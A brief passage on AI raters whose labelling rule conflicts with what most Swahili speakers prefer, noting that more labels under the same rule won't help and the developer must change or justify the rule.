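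If the AI raters apply a rule consistently but most Swahili speakers prefer a different answer from the one it favors, generating more labels with the same rule won't help. The developer then has to change the rule or explain why it should override the speakers' preference.
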